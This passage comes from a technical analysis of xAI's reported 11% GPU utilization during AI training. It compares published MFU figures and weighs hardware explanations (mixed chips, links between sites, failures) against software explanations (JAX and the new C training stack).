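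Beam's MFU fell further when Reflection AI later trained the model to handle long texts. The median was 13.7% with texts of up to about 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with texts of up to about 512,000. Part of that drop occurs because Reflection AI's calculation leaves out attention, which takes up a larger share of the computation in long texts. Goodput in the 32,000-token phase was 81.3%, so about 11% of the chips' peak capacity went toward lasting progress over those 69 hours (13.7% × 81.3%).

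*MegaScale-MoE* also compares ByteDance's own software with Megatron-LM, a widely used open-source package from NVIDIA. On 1,440 chips, ByteDance's software was 1.88 times as fast, which implies another low MFU, about 15%, for Megatron-LM on the same model. ByteDance had a reason to make its own software look good, and it used a version of Megatron-LM that was some months old. But it says it chose the best way of dividing the work for each package, so 15% was a realistic result for a competent team using public software in 2025.

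It is less clear how much of xAI's problem could come from the newness of its chips. *MegaScale-MoE* argues that the MFU of mixture-of-experts models falls as chips get faster, because memory speed doesn't keep up. In NVIDIA's 16-bit tests of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the drop was small, from 32% of the 16-bit peak on 256 H100s to 30% on 256 GB200s. But NVIDIA had tuned its software for both chips, and tuning takes time. Patel and Nishball report that the MFU of a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s rose from 34% to 54% during 2024 through better software alone. The H100 was already in wide use when that year began, so a company that moves to a new generation early should expect to start well below the MFU it can eventually reach.

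### Reinforcement learning

Reflection AI's list of MFU figures has no entry for reinforcement learning, and companies rarely publish one for a complete run, partly because the 6 in the MFU formula covers only the last of three steps. The model first writes many attempts at a task, then a program or another model grades them, and finally the software adjusts the parameters.

Most of the computing goes into writing the attempts. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that writing took 71% of the time on one task, grading 7% and training 22%. For the 32-billion-parameter version of *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 used 20 servers for writing and 8 for training. Reflection AI used between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs for writing for every one it used for training.

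Generating text is also slow on a GPU because a model produces one token at a time, so the chip does little arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory. The attempts also vary in length. Ai2's averaged 14,628 tokens with a limit of 32,000, and it calculated that up to 54% of the computing would have been wasted if every group had waited for its longest attempt. Ai2 avoided this by starting a new attempt whenever one finished. Attempts that use tools add further delays, and *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on software for this kind of training, cites the resulting idle time as a reason high utilization is hard to sustain.

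The MFU of such a run therefore depends heavily on what the company counts. VERL, an open-source package for reinforcement learning, reports MFU only for the parameter updates and ignores the writing, according to *Planner-R1* (2025). That makes the figure look high. A company could also divide the arithmetic of the updates by the peak speed of all the chips, including those that write. If the training chips reach 21%, as in Beam's pre-training, and the ratio of writing to training chips is the one Reflection AI used, the MFU of the whole system is only 3 to 4%, even if no one has made a mistake.

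### Batch size

Costello objects that a company can raise its MFU with a larger batch without training a better model, an objection that would apply even if all companies calculated the figure the same way. For the same amount of text, a larger batch requires fewer exchanges of gradients but also gives the model fewer steps in which to improve.

In ByteDance's tests with a fixed batch, the MFU of its 352-billion-parameter model fell from 32.48% to 27.89% as the company went from 240 to 1,440 chips. When it went from 480 to 1,440 chips and tripled the batch as well, the speed per chip hardly changed. These tests measured only speed, so they don't show whether the model learned as much from each token with the larger batch.

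A larger batch can raise the MFU and still make training slower. For example, if it raised the MFU from 20% to 25%, the chips would process text 1.25 times as fast. But if the model then needed 1.4 times as much text to become equally good, training would take 12% longer.

Mixture-of-experts models make it harder to choose a batch size, because no single size suits all their parts. In Costello's example, each expert processes one token in 32, so a batch of 64 million tokens gives each expert 2 million, which he considers about right. The attention layers process all 64 million and learn little from most of them. He suggests updating the attention layers more often than the experts.

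Costello's real-world example is weaker. He writes that Meta trained Llama 3 with batches of up to 64 million tokens, about 32 times too large, and so wasted 95% of its computing. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 16 million tokens per batch for the 405-billion-parameter model, which is 8 times his threshold of 2 million. He also exaggerates by counting everything above that threshold as waste, since the extra text still makes the gradient somewhat more accurate.

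Ceramic, whose training software Costello is promoting, advertises an MFU of more than 80% on Nvidia's B200 chips. The results he links to are for a model of 8 billion parameters on eight GPUs. Training a model that small on a single server avoids nearly all the communication that slows down large runs. The figure shows how fast the chips can be under easy conditions, but it isn't a fair target for a company with hundreds of thousands of them.

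The objection could still matter for xAI because its clusters are large. Llama 3's batch of 16 million tokens gave each of 8,192 chips about 2,000 tokens per step. The same batch spread over 100,000 chips would give each chip 160 tokens, fewer than Costello's minimum of 256 for one efficient matrix multiplication. A company that trains one model on that many chips has to accept either a lower MFU or a larger batch, and the lower MFU may be the better choice.

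However, a sensible batch size is unlikely to explain most of the gap. For a run at 11% to be as good as one at 40%, the faster run would have to waste nearly three-quarters of its text. There is also no sign that xAI had accepted a low MFU on purpose, and Nicolls is unlikely to have called a deliberate choice embarrassing.

### Which readings of 11% would be poor

If 11% was the MFU of xAI's main pre-training run while it was running steadily on texts of ordinary length, measured against the 16-bit peak, it was unusually low. Beam's MFU was almost twice as high, DeepSeek's was more than three times as high on older chips, and even ByteDance's Megatron-LM baseline did better.

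If xAI divided by the 8-bit peak, whether 11% was unusually low depends on whether the run did its arithmetic in 16 or 8 bits. For a 16-bit run, 11% would be about as good as Beam, which is well short of the best but not appalling. For an 8-bit run, it would be only a little over half of the 19 to 21% of the 8-bit peak that other such runs have reached.

An 11% figure would be unremarkable for training on long texts if xAI left attention out of the count, since Beam's figures in that phase were 13.7% and 7.7%. It would be a good result for reinforcement learning if xAI counted only the parameter updates but divided by the speed of all the chips. It would be a bad result if xAI left the chips that generate text out of both the count and the speed.

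The Information's wording suggests that the 11% is an average over all of xAI's chips. That would be the hardest kind of figure to judge, because the published figures are for single runs. Beam's pre-training used about 14% of the chips' 16-bit peak over its whole duration, including interruptions. If all of a company's runs did as well as that but a fifth of its chips were idle, its average would be about 11%.

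## The view that the hardware was at fault

According to the hardware explanation, xAI trained slowly because its chips ran at different speeds, part of its network was old, and its data centers were too far apart to work as one. This explanation rests mainly on a June 2026 Bloomberg report about Colossus 1, the older of xAI's two Memphis-area sites. The problems it describes are plausible, but they would produce a figure as low as 11% only under fairly unusual conditions.

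### The computers in spring 2026

The best counts come from the research organizations Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis, and from SpaceX itself. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026) combine satellite images with company disclosures. SemiAnalysis's *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) contains independent estimates. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share sale, gives the company's own figures. ServeTheHome's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* provides an eyewitness account of the network at Colossus 1.

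Epoch AI converts all chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. Its analysis *Largest AI Data Center* calls the figures for Colossus 1 and 2 more reliable than most because xAI disclosed the types and numbers of chips.

| Site and date | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Network | First chips running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, April 2026 | 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s, 30,000 GB200s | 276,000 | 340 megawatts (Epoch AI); about 300 (Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues) | Ethernet; 400 gigabits per second for each GPU in the original servers | August 2024 |
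| Colossus 2, April 2026 | 110,000 GB200s, 110,000 GB300s | 556,000 | 490 megawatts (Epoch AI); 430 (SpaceX) | Not known | By October 2025 |
| Both sites, spring 2026 | About 450,000 | 832,000 | 830 megawatts (Epoch AI); 1,000 (SpaceX) | – | – |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 110,000 GB200s, at least 330,000 GB300s | 1,112,000 | 946 megawatts | Not known | – |

The sources nearly agree about Colossus 1 but differ more about the total. SpaceX's figure of 1.0 gigawatt, for 31 March, is the number of installed GPUs multiplied by their power draw. According to the prospectus, it doesn't represent actual consumption or utilization. The gap of 170 megawatts would be enough to power about 85,000 more GB300s, at the two kilowatts per chip implied by the prospectus. SpaceX may have counted chips from its next phase of construction that were installed but not yet running. That would also help to explain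 why The Information counted around 500,000 GPUs, some 50,000 more than Epoch AI.

Blackwell chips made up more than half of the GPUs in spring 2026 and about three-quarters of their combined peak speed.

Colossus 2 doubled in size within about two months of the memo. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at 946 megawatts in November, second only to an Amazon site that Anthropic uses. Morales's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (2026) reported in September that the company's total would reach nearly 1.44 million GPUs. The planned 660,000 is three times the 220,000 GB300s that the prospectus gives for one phase of expansion, so the addition may consist of three more buildings of that size.

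### Bloomberg's report

Ludlow (2026) described the technical trouble in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, which Bloomberg published on the day of SpaceX's listing. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told him that the company had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses working as a single cluster, but had run into "latency issues" when it connected Colossus 1 to two other sites more than ten miles away. Aging network equipment made the delays worse.

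Colossus 1's mix of chips was another complication. According to these people, it had Hopper and Blackwell chips as well as "some older accelerators", while Colossus 2 and Colossus 3 were built more uniformly around Blackwell. Ludlow explains that older chips can force faster ones to wait, so the whole cluster runs at close to the speed of its slowest hardware. SpaceX decided that Colossus 1 would be worth more as a rental and leased it to Anthropic instead of continuing to work on these problems. SpaceX didn't respond to Ludlow's request for comment.

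"Colossus 3" is probably the part of the newer complex that lies across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX uses the name Colossus II for its data centers in both Memphis and Southaven, and Epoch AI also treats them as one site.

The prospectus is hard to reconcile with the report. SpaceX claims in the prospectus to have been the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", but it reaches one gigawatt only by counting Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together. "Coherent" would normally mean that all the chips can work on the same model, which Ludlow's sources say the company failed to achieve. But the prospectus's glossary doesn't define the word, and SpaceX may have used it loosely.

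Some later accounts go further than Bloomberg did. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* rules out surplus capacity as a reason for the lease and attributes it entirely to technical failure. Ludlow wrote only that xAI wasn't making full use of the site, and technical failure and surplus capacity could both have contributed to that. Fortune (2026) gives a commercial reason, that Grok had too few users to fill Colossus 1.

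Ludlow doesn't mention the memo or the 11%, and he doesn't say when xAI tried to connect the sites. If the attempt was under way in March, it could have lowered the figure Nicolls saw. If xAI had already given up by then, the report explains the lease but not the memo.

### Chips of different speeds

If a fast chip and a slow chip get the same amount of work in each training step, the fast one sits idle until the slow one finishes. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and a GB200 about 2,500 trillion. If both work at the H100's pace, they do 2 × 989 = 1,978 trillion FLOP per second, or 57% of their combined peak of 3,489 trillion.

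The loss depends on the mix of chips. The table applies the same calculation to xAI's sites, using Epoch AI's estimate that each Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100s. The last column assumes that the run would have reached 40% MFU on identical chips.

| Chips that share one job equally | Share of combined peak available | Resulting MFU |
|---|---|---|
| All of Colossus 1 | 83% | 33% |
| One H100 and one GB200 | 57% | 23% |
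| All 450,000 chips at both sites | 54% | 22% |
| One H100 and a very large number of GB200s | 40% | 16% |

Colossus 1 loses the least because H100s and H200s have the same peak speed, and only 30,000 of its 230,000 chips are faster. Even in the worst case, with one H100 slowing down a huge number of GB200s, the MFU would be 16%, so mixing these two generations can't by itself lower it from 40% to 11%.

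The "older accelerators" could in principle have reduced MFU more. If Colossus 1 had included chips a third as fast as an H100, and every chip had received an equal share of the work, the site would have been limited to 28% of its peak and the MFU would have been about 11%. But neither Epoch AI nor Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues list any such chips, so there were probably few of them, and engineers could have left them out of the job with almost no loss of computing power.

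Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* makes the fullest case against mixing chips, based on a report by the South Korean broker Mirae Asset Securities. The article attributes the 11% to the mix at Colossus 1 and calls the effect "exponential" at 220,000 chips. The broker's own chip counts don't support this. With 200,000 Hopper chips and 20,000 GB200s, giving every chip an equal share of the work would still leave 88% of peak performance available, and that percentage would be the same for a cluster a tenth of the size with the same mix.

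Engineers can also avoid most of the loss. With data parallelism, the software can keep each copy of the model on one type of chip and give the faster copies more to do. If a GB200 processes five texts for every two on an H100, they finish at almost the same time and the pair can use 99% of its combined peak. The software has to support unequal shares, and engineers have to weight the gradients to match. A simpler option is to run separate jobs on the Hopper and Blackwell chips.

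The hardware explanation looks more plausible if xAI's realistic starting point was lower than 40%. For example, dividing the work equally among all 450,000 of xAI's GPUs would have reduced an MFU like Beam's 21% to 11%. The match is probably a coincidence, though, since it requires a single job to have run across both sites and given each GB300 no more work than an H100.

### Distance and bandwidth

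"Latency issues" could refer to two problems. Strictly, latency is the time a signal takes to arrive, which depends on distance and the equipment along the way. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second, and a low-bandwidth link also leaves chips idle. Ludlow mentions both older and lower-bandwidth links as possible causes of delay.

Distance alone should have been a minor problem. Light travels through glass fiber at roughly 200,000 kilometers per second, so it covers ten miles (16 kilometers) in 0.08 milliseconds. A training step can take several seconds. Even if detours and switches made the trip ten times as long, one exchange per step would add less than a millisecond each way.

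The delay matters only if the sites have to exchange data very often. Suppose xAI had used tensor parallelism between the sites, so that every layer was split between two buildings. A model with 100 layers and four exchanges per layer would wait 400 × 0.08 = 32 milliseconds on each microbatch, or 1.6 seconds in a step with 50 microbatches. But engineers normally keep these exchanges within a server or a rack, and send only gradients over long distances.

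Bandwidth limits how quickly sites can exchange gradients. A model with a trillion parameters has about two terabytes (16 terabits) of gradients at two bytes each. If each site first combines the gradients from its own chips, only one set has to cross in each direction. Sending that set over a link of 10 terabits per second takes about 1.6 seconds, which is 20,000 times as long as the signal takes to travel through the fiber.

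The next table shows how much this could slow a run. It assumes that the chips calculate for three seconds per step, that the MFU would be 40% without the exchange, and that the chips do nothing else while they wait.

| Link between the sites | Time for one exchange | MFU with an exchange every step | MFU with an exchange every ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 terabits per second | 0.16 seconds | 38% | 40% |
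| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 26% | 38% |
| 2 terabits per second | 8 seconds | 11% | 32% |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 6% | 26% |

So a slow link between sites, unlike a mix of Hopper and Blackwell chips, could produce an MFU of 11% by itself. ServeTheHome reports that each eight-GPU server at Colossus 1 had about 3.6 terabits per second of network bandwidth, so a 2-terabit link between sites would be slower than a single server's connection. The capacity of xAI's links between sites isn't public.

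Assuming three seconds of calculation per step makes slow links look less harmful. If more chips cut the calculation to half a second per step, a 10-terabit link would reduce the MFU from 40% to about 10%. Larger models also have more gradients to exchange, and SpaceX expected its next models to reach several trillion parameters.

However, the chips can keep working during much of the exchange, because it can overlap with the backward pass, which takes about two of the three seconds in the example. A 1.6-second exchange could then add little or no time to the step. The sites can also train separately for several steps before combining their results, although the copies of the model diverge in the meantime and may learn less from each text. And although a company can't change the speed of light, it can increase bandwidth by installing more fiber and faster equipment.

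Reinforcement learning can also use a distant site, because the chips that generate attempts at tasks don't have to stay in step with the chips that train the model. An attempt of 15,000 tokens takes about 60 kilobytes at four bytes per token. The updated parameters of a trillion-parameter model take two terabytes, but even a 1-terabit-per-second link could deliver them in 16 seconds, and the chips generating attempts could keep using the old parameters until the new ones arrived. xAI could therefore have generated attempts on Colossus 1 and trained the model on Colossus 2.

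At least one competitor seems to have made training across sites work. When Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called Colossus 1 the largest single cluster in operation, they set Google apart as the "master of multi-datacenter-training". They made the remark in passing and gave no efficiency figures. Google also designs its own chips and had much longer than xAI to build its networks. Its example suggests that training across distant sites is feasible, but doesn't show that xAI could have copied the method in a few months.

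### The network inside Colossus 1

The aging equipment that Ludlow mentions may have been inside Colossus 1 rather than between the sites. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%*, a short summary of The Information's 1 May article, attributes part of the problem to limited bandwidth and latency in synchronizing "tens of thousands of GPUs". Both would be a problem even within one building. The summary is weak evidence, since it doesn't say who made the diagnosis or which site it applied to.

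There is better evidence that the network worked well when it was new. NVIDIA (2024) reported that the network maintained 95% data throughput while 100,000 GPUs trained Grok, compared with 60% for standard Ethernet, and that collisions between data flows caused no packet loss. NVIDIA sold xAI the equipment, so it had an interest in reporting good results. The throughput figure also doesn't measure how long the chips waited for data. Still, a network with a serious basic fault is unlikely to have performed this well.

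xAI kept expanding the site afterwards. Epoch AI notes that in February 2025, when Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips, the company reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. This shows that very large jobs were possible there, although not that they were efficient. The 30,000 GB200s arrived about five months later, so a network that worked well for 100,000 Hopper chips in 2024 may have worked less well for the larger, mixed cluster.

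The original network was less than two years old at the time of the memo, but Nvidia had already released faster equipment. Nvidia's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* describes newer network cards that give each GPU 800 gigabits per second, twice as much as the original cards at Colossus 1. That difference is too small to explain the 11% MFU. Even if the chips had spent half of every step waiting for the network, cards twice as fast would have shortened the step by only a quarter and raised the MFU to about 15%.

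xAI also had a reputation for setting up its GPUs the way Nvidia recommends, which is one reason The Information called the low figure surprising. This makes a basic mistake in the layout of Colossus 1 less likely. It says little about the connections between sites, where xAI would have had to design more of the system itself.

### Failures, power and cooling

Ludlow's report leaves out some other hardware problems that can lower MFU. SemiAnalysis lists power limits and unreliable communication among the usual causes, and adds that unreliable hardware lowers MFU significantly. According to NVIDIA, xAI started training at Colossus 1 only 19 days after the first rack arrived. Building that quickly could leave more faulty cables and chips to find later.

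Failures matter more as a job gets larger. Beam had about one interruption every five hours on 6,144 GPUs. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 GPUs would have one every 19 minutes. With restarts as long as Beam's typical 9.7 minutes, the larger run would spend half its time restarting, not counting the time needed to repeat lost work. An MFU of 40% during steady running would then fall to about 20% over the whole period.

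Companies that train at this scale have strong reasons to recover faster, for example by keeping spare chips ready, so xAI's losses may have been much smaller. There is no direct evidence that its hardware failed unusually often. But the calculation shows that a cluster with good chips and a good network can still perform badly if one job uses too much of it at once.

A shortage of power or cooling would also lower MFU, because the chips would run more slowly while their theoretical peak stayed the same. Both sites had limited cooling at some point before the memo. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 lost about a quarter of its usable computing power in September 2025, after xAI removed some of its chillers, but had recovered by November. 3DTested reported that in January 2026 Colossus 2 had about 350 megawatts of cooling, too little for the 550,000 Blackwell chips that xAI had advertised.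 However, Epoch AI estimates that the chips running there at the time needed only 239 megawatts. The shortage limited the site's growth but probably didn't slow the chips already running.

### Which computers the 11% describes

The hardware explanation depends on which chips the 11% figure covers. Tom's Hardware and King of Computer Media apply it to Colossus 1, which had fewer than half of the GPUs that The Information counted.

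Colossus 1 alone can't explain the average MFU of 11% across both sites. Colossus 2 had two-thirds of the combined peak speed in April. If it had been training at an MFU of 40%, the average would have been 27% even with every chip at Colossus 1 switched off. For the average to be 11%, Colossus 2 must have been at 16.5% or lower, despite its newer and more uniform chips.

The average may have been low because much of Colossus 2 wasn't training yet. Its 110,000 GB300s were new, and Epoch AI first counts them as running on 6 April, two days before Business Insider's article. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues point out that GPUs start work some time after their building is ready. If only the 110,000 GB200s were training, at a respectable 33%, and xAI counted all its other chips at 0%, the average would have been 11%. The cause would then have been chips that were idle, newly installed or busy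 with other work, rather than a slow network.

The 11% may instead describe one large run at Colossus 2. SpaceX says in its prospectus that Grok 5 was training there, and a Mirae Asset report cited by Tom's Hardware says xAI had moved its main training there before the lease. Both accounts date from after the memo, so the move may have been recent. If the run was entirely at Colossus 2, the mix of Hopper and Blackwell chips and the ten-mile links to Colossus 1 did not affect its speed. The newness of the chips or the training stack, which xAI was rewriting, could have.

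The hardware explanation is most plausible if the 11% comes from an attempt to train one model across all the campuses, because several moderate losses could then have combined. Dividing the work equally would reduce an MFU of 40% to 22%. A 10-terabit link with an exchange after every three-second step would reduce it to 14%, and interruptions that caused losses as large as Beam's would lower the average for the whole period to 11%. Ludlow's sources describe this situation, but there is no evidence that xAI was attempting such a run in the weeks the figure covers.

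A mixed fleet also makes it easier to miscalculate MFU, because each type of chip has its own peak speed. If someone at xAI had used the Blackwell peak for all 450,000 GPUs, the combined peak would have been more than a third too high, and a true MFU of 15% would have appeared as 11%.

Nicolls's two-month deadline may also be evidence against a hardware fault. Two months is long enough to change software or move jobs to other chips, but sounds short for replacing old chips or rebuilding a network. This argument is weaker for xAI than it would be for most companies, because xAI had brought its 110,000 GB300s online in 64 days, according to SpaceX.

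## The view that the software was at fault

On 28 May 2026, seven weeks after Business Insider reported on the memo, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had almost finished a new training stack, the software that divides a training run among the chips and carries it out. He said it could be more than ten times as fast for large runs as JAX, the Google framework underlying xAI's old stack. SpaceX probably thinks the software was a large part of the problem, since it is replacing it so soon after the memo. JAX has weaknesses on big Nvidia clusters, but in most published tests they reduce speed by far less than the 90% that a tenfold speedup would imply.

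The timing fits Nicolls's plan to improve performance significantly within two months. xAI's job notice *Software Engineer* is another hint. The job is in the compute infrastructure team and involves writing GPU code in C, C++ and Nvidia's low-level chip languages to speed up Grok's training. Business Insider linked Nicolls's remark about low performance to the same team, so he could have meant software as easily as machines. Mujtaba also blamed poorly optimized software when he wrote about the 11%.

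### How JAX works

In 2023 xAI announced that it had created Grok with a custom stack based on Kubernetes, Rust and JAX. Kubernetes assigns programs to machines, and Rust is a programming language. JAX handles the model itself, roughly as follows:

1. A programmer writes the model in Python as operations on whole arrays of numbers, such as "multiply this matrix by that one", almost as if it were going to run on a single chip.
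2. The programmer arranges the real chips in a grid. Four servers with eight GPUs each might become a grid of four rows and eight columns. Short notes in the code say which side of each array to split along the rows or columns.
3. JAX records the operations and derives the backward pass from them.
4. A compiler called XLA turns the result into a program for the chips. It fuses small operations, so that a chip doesn't have to write every intermediate result to memory and read it back. It also splits the arrays, inserts the exchanges between chips and chooses the order of the work.
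5. Every chip runs the same program on its own share of the data.

*Scaling Deep Learning Training with MPMD Pipeline Parallelism* (Xhebraj, Lee et al., 2024) illustrates this with a layer of two matrices on two GPUs. If the GPUs form a grid of two rows and one column, each gets a full copy of both matrices and half the batch, which is data parallelism. If the grid has one row and two columns, the compiler gives each GPU half of each matrix and adds an exchange to sum the partial results, which is tensor parallelism. The layer's code is the same in both cases.

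Engineers can therefore try many ways of dividing a model without rewriting it, but they give up some control. If the compiler chooses a poor order or puts an exchange in the wrong place, they have to steer it with hints or write that part by hand.

### Where it loses time on Nvidia clusters

Running the same program on every chip works well when fast links connect them all. On Nvidia's systems, those links stop at the edge of a server or rack. A GB300 can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with the other 71 GPUs in its rack, but only 0.1 terabytes (800 gigabits) per second with the rest of the cluster through its network card. Pipeline parallelism moves little data, so it suits the slower network.

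Pipeline parallelism is also where standard JAX is weakest. It requires different chips to do different things at the same moment, and JAX can express only one simple version of it. Xhebraj and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, describe several costs:

- All stages must have the same structure.
- Idle stages carry out calculations whose results the software throws away.
- Every stage waits for the slowest one at each turn of the loop.
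- Each GPU finishes the forward passes for all microbatches before it starts any backward pass, so it has to keep the intermediate results of all of them, or recompute them later.

A better schedule starts each backward pass as early as possible, which can reduce the memory for intermediate results by a factor of two or three. Xhebraj and colleagues built an extension called JaxPP that allows such schedules. In a test on 128 H100s with a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), JaxPP was 44.6% faster than JAX's built-in pipeline, mostly because it avoided recomputation, which had affected the step time by about 20%.

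That is a large gain, but far less than tenfold. Nvidia had published this remedy 16 months before the memo. It isn't known whether xAI used it.

The compiler can also lose time in smaller ways. Lee, Lan and colleagues (2025) describe Apple's JAX-based training software in *AXLearn*. They found that Nvidia's Megatron-LM was faster on a 70-billion-parameter model because PyTorch, the framework beneath it, currently allows finer scheduling on GPUs than XLA does. They also had to add hand-written routines for chips on which they considered the compiler less mature, including GPUs.

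### What Musk announced

Musk's short post is the main source on the new stack. He wrote that the stack was in C, that it "exact-maps" to 220,000 GB300s with 800-gigabit network cards, and that it made heavy use of pipeline parallelism while "getting as close to bare metal as possible". C is a programming language that gives programmers direct control over memory. Getting close to "bare metal" means having as few layers of other software as possible between the program and the hardware.

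He didn't explain "exact-maps". It probably means that the stack fixes in advance which part of the model each chip holds and which chips it exchanges data with, whereas JAX has to work for any grid. This would let engineers place neighboring pipeline stages close together and keep the heaviest exchanges inside a rack. The emphasis on pipeline parallelism makes sense because JAX handles it poorly.

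The 220,000 GB300s are twice as many as Epoch AI counted at Colossus 2 in April, so Musk was describing a stack for a larger and more uniform set of chips than the fleet behind the 11% figure. The network cards are standard in Nvidia's GB300 systems.

Later that day Musk said that the stack contained a small amount of C++, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Builds Custom AI Training Stack for 220,000 GPUs* (2026), and that the company planned another stack in C for inference (running finished models). This second stack would also generate the text for reinforcement learning on large blocks of GB300s. Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026) reports that Musk intended the training stack for Grok 5.

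Basenor notes that version 1.0 wasn't finished and that the company had published no benchmarks. So the tenfold gain was a forecast, and Musk himself called it "potential". About a month later, according to Дорошенко's Ukrainian news article *Прощавай, Python*, he promised to speed up Grok within three months by moving its software to C and C++ and tuning it for GB300s. He may have meant the inference stack. If he meant the training stack, the earlier description of it as "almost finished" was optimistic.

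### The report of less than 10%

SemiAnalysis responded to the announcement in a post on X. PulseAugur's *xAI's Grok framework replaces NVIDIA JAX GPUs for major customer* reproduces only the opening, in which SemiAnalysis calls xAI the biggest customer for JAX on Nvidia GPUs. SemiAnalysis says xAI would rather "vibe code" a C framework with Grok Build, xAI's AI coding tool, and that xAI's JAX stack "reportedly" had an MFU below 10%. The excerpt ends as SemiAnalysis begins to say how long xAI had been the main focus of Nvidia's JAX team.

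gentic.news' *xAI Drops JAX, Builds Custom C Training Framework After <10% MFU* gives the missing period as two years. That page and PulseAugur's are both AI-written summaries and need some caution. PulseAugur misread the post and suggested that xAI might be reconsidering its choice of GPUs, when it was only replacing the software. But two years is plausible, because xAI was building Colossus 1 in mid-2024.

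SemiAnalysis knows the industry well, but the word "reportedly" suggests that it was passing on someone else's figure. It may have had its own source at Nvidia or xAI, or it may have been recalling The Information's 11% loosely or working backwards from Musk's tenfold claim. The post therefore adds only a little to the evidence that xAI's MFU was low.

If Nvidia did help xAI for two years, it is less likely that xAI had simply neglected its software, because few JAX users had such expert support. But the help is also consistent with faulty software. The biggest user of JAX on GPUs would be the first to run into problems that appear only on very large clusters, and a team can spend two years on a problem without solving it.

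### Can the new stack be ten times as fast?

MFU can't exceed 100%, so a run that becomes ten times as fast on the same chips, at the same precision, must have started at 10% or lower. Costello infers that xAI's old stack must have been below 8%, because no training run can be faster than the matrix multiplications in it, and his company's best result for those is a little over 80%.

The table shows how large the gain would be if xAI had started at 11%, and how low it must have started for the gain to be tenfold.

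| MFU with the new stack | Gain from 11% | Starting point for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, the theoretical limit | 9.1 times | 10% |
| 80%, Costello's practical limit | 7.3 times | 8% |
| 40%, a very good large run | 3.6 times | 4% |
| 21%, Beam's pre-training | 1.9 times | 2.1% |

Taken literally, then, a reported MFU of 11% and a gain of "over an order of magnitude" are incompatible. Several things could reconcile them:

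- **Lower precision.** At 11% of its 16-bit peak, a GB300 does 248 trillion FLOP per second. Ten times as much is 2,475 trillion, which is 110% of the 16-bit peak but only 55% of the 8-bit peak. Arithmetic in 4 bits would raise the limit further. gentic.news reports that Nvidia's 4-bit format made training in JAX 1.8 times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic for models of up to 70 billion parameters. But then part of the gain would come from the number format and not from the new stack.
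- **A mix of chips.** If the older Hoppers trained at 30% and the Blackwells, with three-quarters of the combined peak speed, at 5%, the company's average would be about 11%, and a tenfold gain on the Blackwells alone would take them to 50%.
- **The size of the run.** Musk limited his claim to large training runs. The average could have been 11% while the largest job, which spends the most time on communication, ran at half that.
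- **Lost time.** Musk may have been comparing how long a run takes from start to finish. If steps ran at 11% but only 60% of the time led to lasting progress, the old stack would have delivered 6.6% of the peak, and a tenfold gain would take it to 66%.
- **Exaggeration.** "Over an order of magnitude" may just have been a loose way of saying "much faster".

The lower-precision explanation is possible in theory but would require an extraordinary result. In July 2026 NVIDIA announced a world record for pre-training DeepSeek-V3, at 1,648 trillion FLOP per second on each of 256 GB300s. Even that is less than seven times the starting point of 248 trillion. xAI would have had to beat the record by 50%, on a cluster hundreds of times as large.

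### Nvidia's tenfold gain within JAX

The same announcement contains the best evidence that JAX could have been very slow on xAI's newest chips. Over six months, Nvidia's engineers made JAX nearly ten times as fast at training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300s by changing only the software. JAX ended at 1,025 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, so it must have started at a little over 100 trillion, about 5% of the 16-bit peak or 2 to 3% of the 8-bit peak.

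If the six months ended around the announcement on 21 July, they began in January 2026. A company that used standard JAX to train a large mixture-of-experts model on GB300s that winter could easily have had an MFU below 10%. This makes SemiAnalysis's figure much more believable but doesn't prove it, because xAI had its own modified stack and perhaps early access to Nvidia's improvements, and its GB300s had only just started running when the memo came out.

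The tenfold claim also depends heavily on which version of JAX Musk had in mind. Ten times JAX's January speed is a little over 1,000 trillion FLOP per second. By July, JAX was running at about that speed, and Nvidia's Megatron Core was more than 50% faster. Ten times JAX's July speed would be 10,250 trillion FLOP per second, more than twice the GB300's 8-bit peak. So if Musk meant the January version, xAI's new stack could be ten times as fast as the JAX it replaced and still be slower than Megatron Core, which any company can download.

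Nvidia has an interest in showing that its chips keep getting faster, and 256 GPUs is a small test by xAI's standards. JAX kept 97% of its speed per GPU when Nvidia went from 256 to 1,024 chips, but a run on 100,000 would be a much harder test. Still, the announcement weakens the case for abandoning JAX, because JAX was already getting much of what xAI wanted from a new stack.

### Costello's recipe for a fast stack

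Costello published his advice to xAI the day after Musk's post. It is the most detailed public account of what a stack "close to bare metal" might do differently, but he had no inside knowledge of xAI's plans. He was also promoting Ceramic's software, which is built on the principles he recommended.

| Step | What engineers do | Gain, according to Costello |
|---|---|---|
| Drop automatic differentiation | Write the backward pass by hand instead of having the software derive it | 10% |
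| Fuse operations | Combine the small operations around each matrix multiplication | 10% |
| Fix the memory layout | Reserve permanent blocks for parameters and gradients, arranged so that the network can send them without copying | No figure |
| Schedule explicitly | Work out how long each calculation and transfer takes, and start each transfer at the right moment instead of using parallel queues | 10% |
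| Break up modules | Postpone calculations that nothing is waiting for until there is a transfer to overlap them with | 5% |
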